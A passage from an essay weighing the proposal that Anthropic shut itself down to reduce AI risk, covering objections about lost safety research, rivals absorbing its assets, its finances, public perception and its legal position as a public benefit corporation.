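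The obvious objection is that the world would lose its most careful lab's safety research. Supporters answer that much of this research doesn't need the newest model, and that researchers could negotiate access to other companies' models. In a milder version of their proposal, similar to letting a rival overtake, the lab would spend all its money on safety research and international coordination. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, enough for 13 years at $10 billion a year. But its computing commitments are about six times its funds on hand, so it would first have to cancel or resell most of them.

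If Anthropic shut down, its rivals would probably buy its assets. They could also take over its customers and hire the engineers who would rather build models than campaign against them. Unless the shutdown persuaded governments to act, it might therefore speed up the least careful companies, at least for a while.

People might also misread the announcement. One sceptic of the proposal predicts the public would think a loss-making company was inventing an excuse for failure, and thinks only OpenAI or Anthropic is prominent enough to be taken seriously. Anthropic's finances make that suspicion less plausible than it once was. Mowshowitz considers the company profitable and puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. Investors could object, but as a public benefit corporation Anthropic must weigh their interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects,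 so supporters believe the decision would be legal.

Amodei's objections to a general halt, especially that authoritarian states might build AI first, also apply here. In the invented example with two careless labs, a shutdown by the careful lab with a one-in-ten chance of persuading the government to stop both would reduce the total risk as much as carrying on with a one-in-five chance of persuading it. Shutting down would be more attractive if the careful lab's own system carried more than the assumed 5% risk, and less attractive if rivals would absorb its chips and staff.

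Many people would accept a shutdown in principle, but only later. Supporters of a shutdown ask them which conditions would justify it, how a lab would recognise them, and why anyone should expect the lab to follow through. Until February 2026, Anthropic could have cited its commitment to pause as part of the answer.
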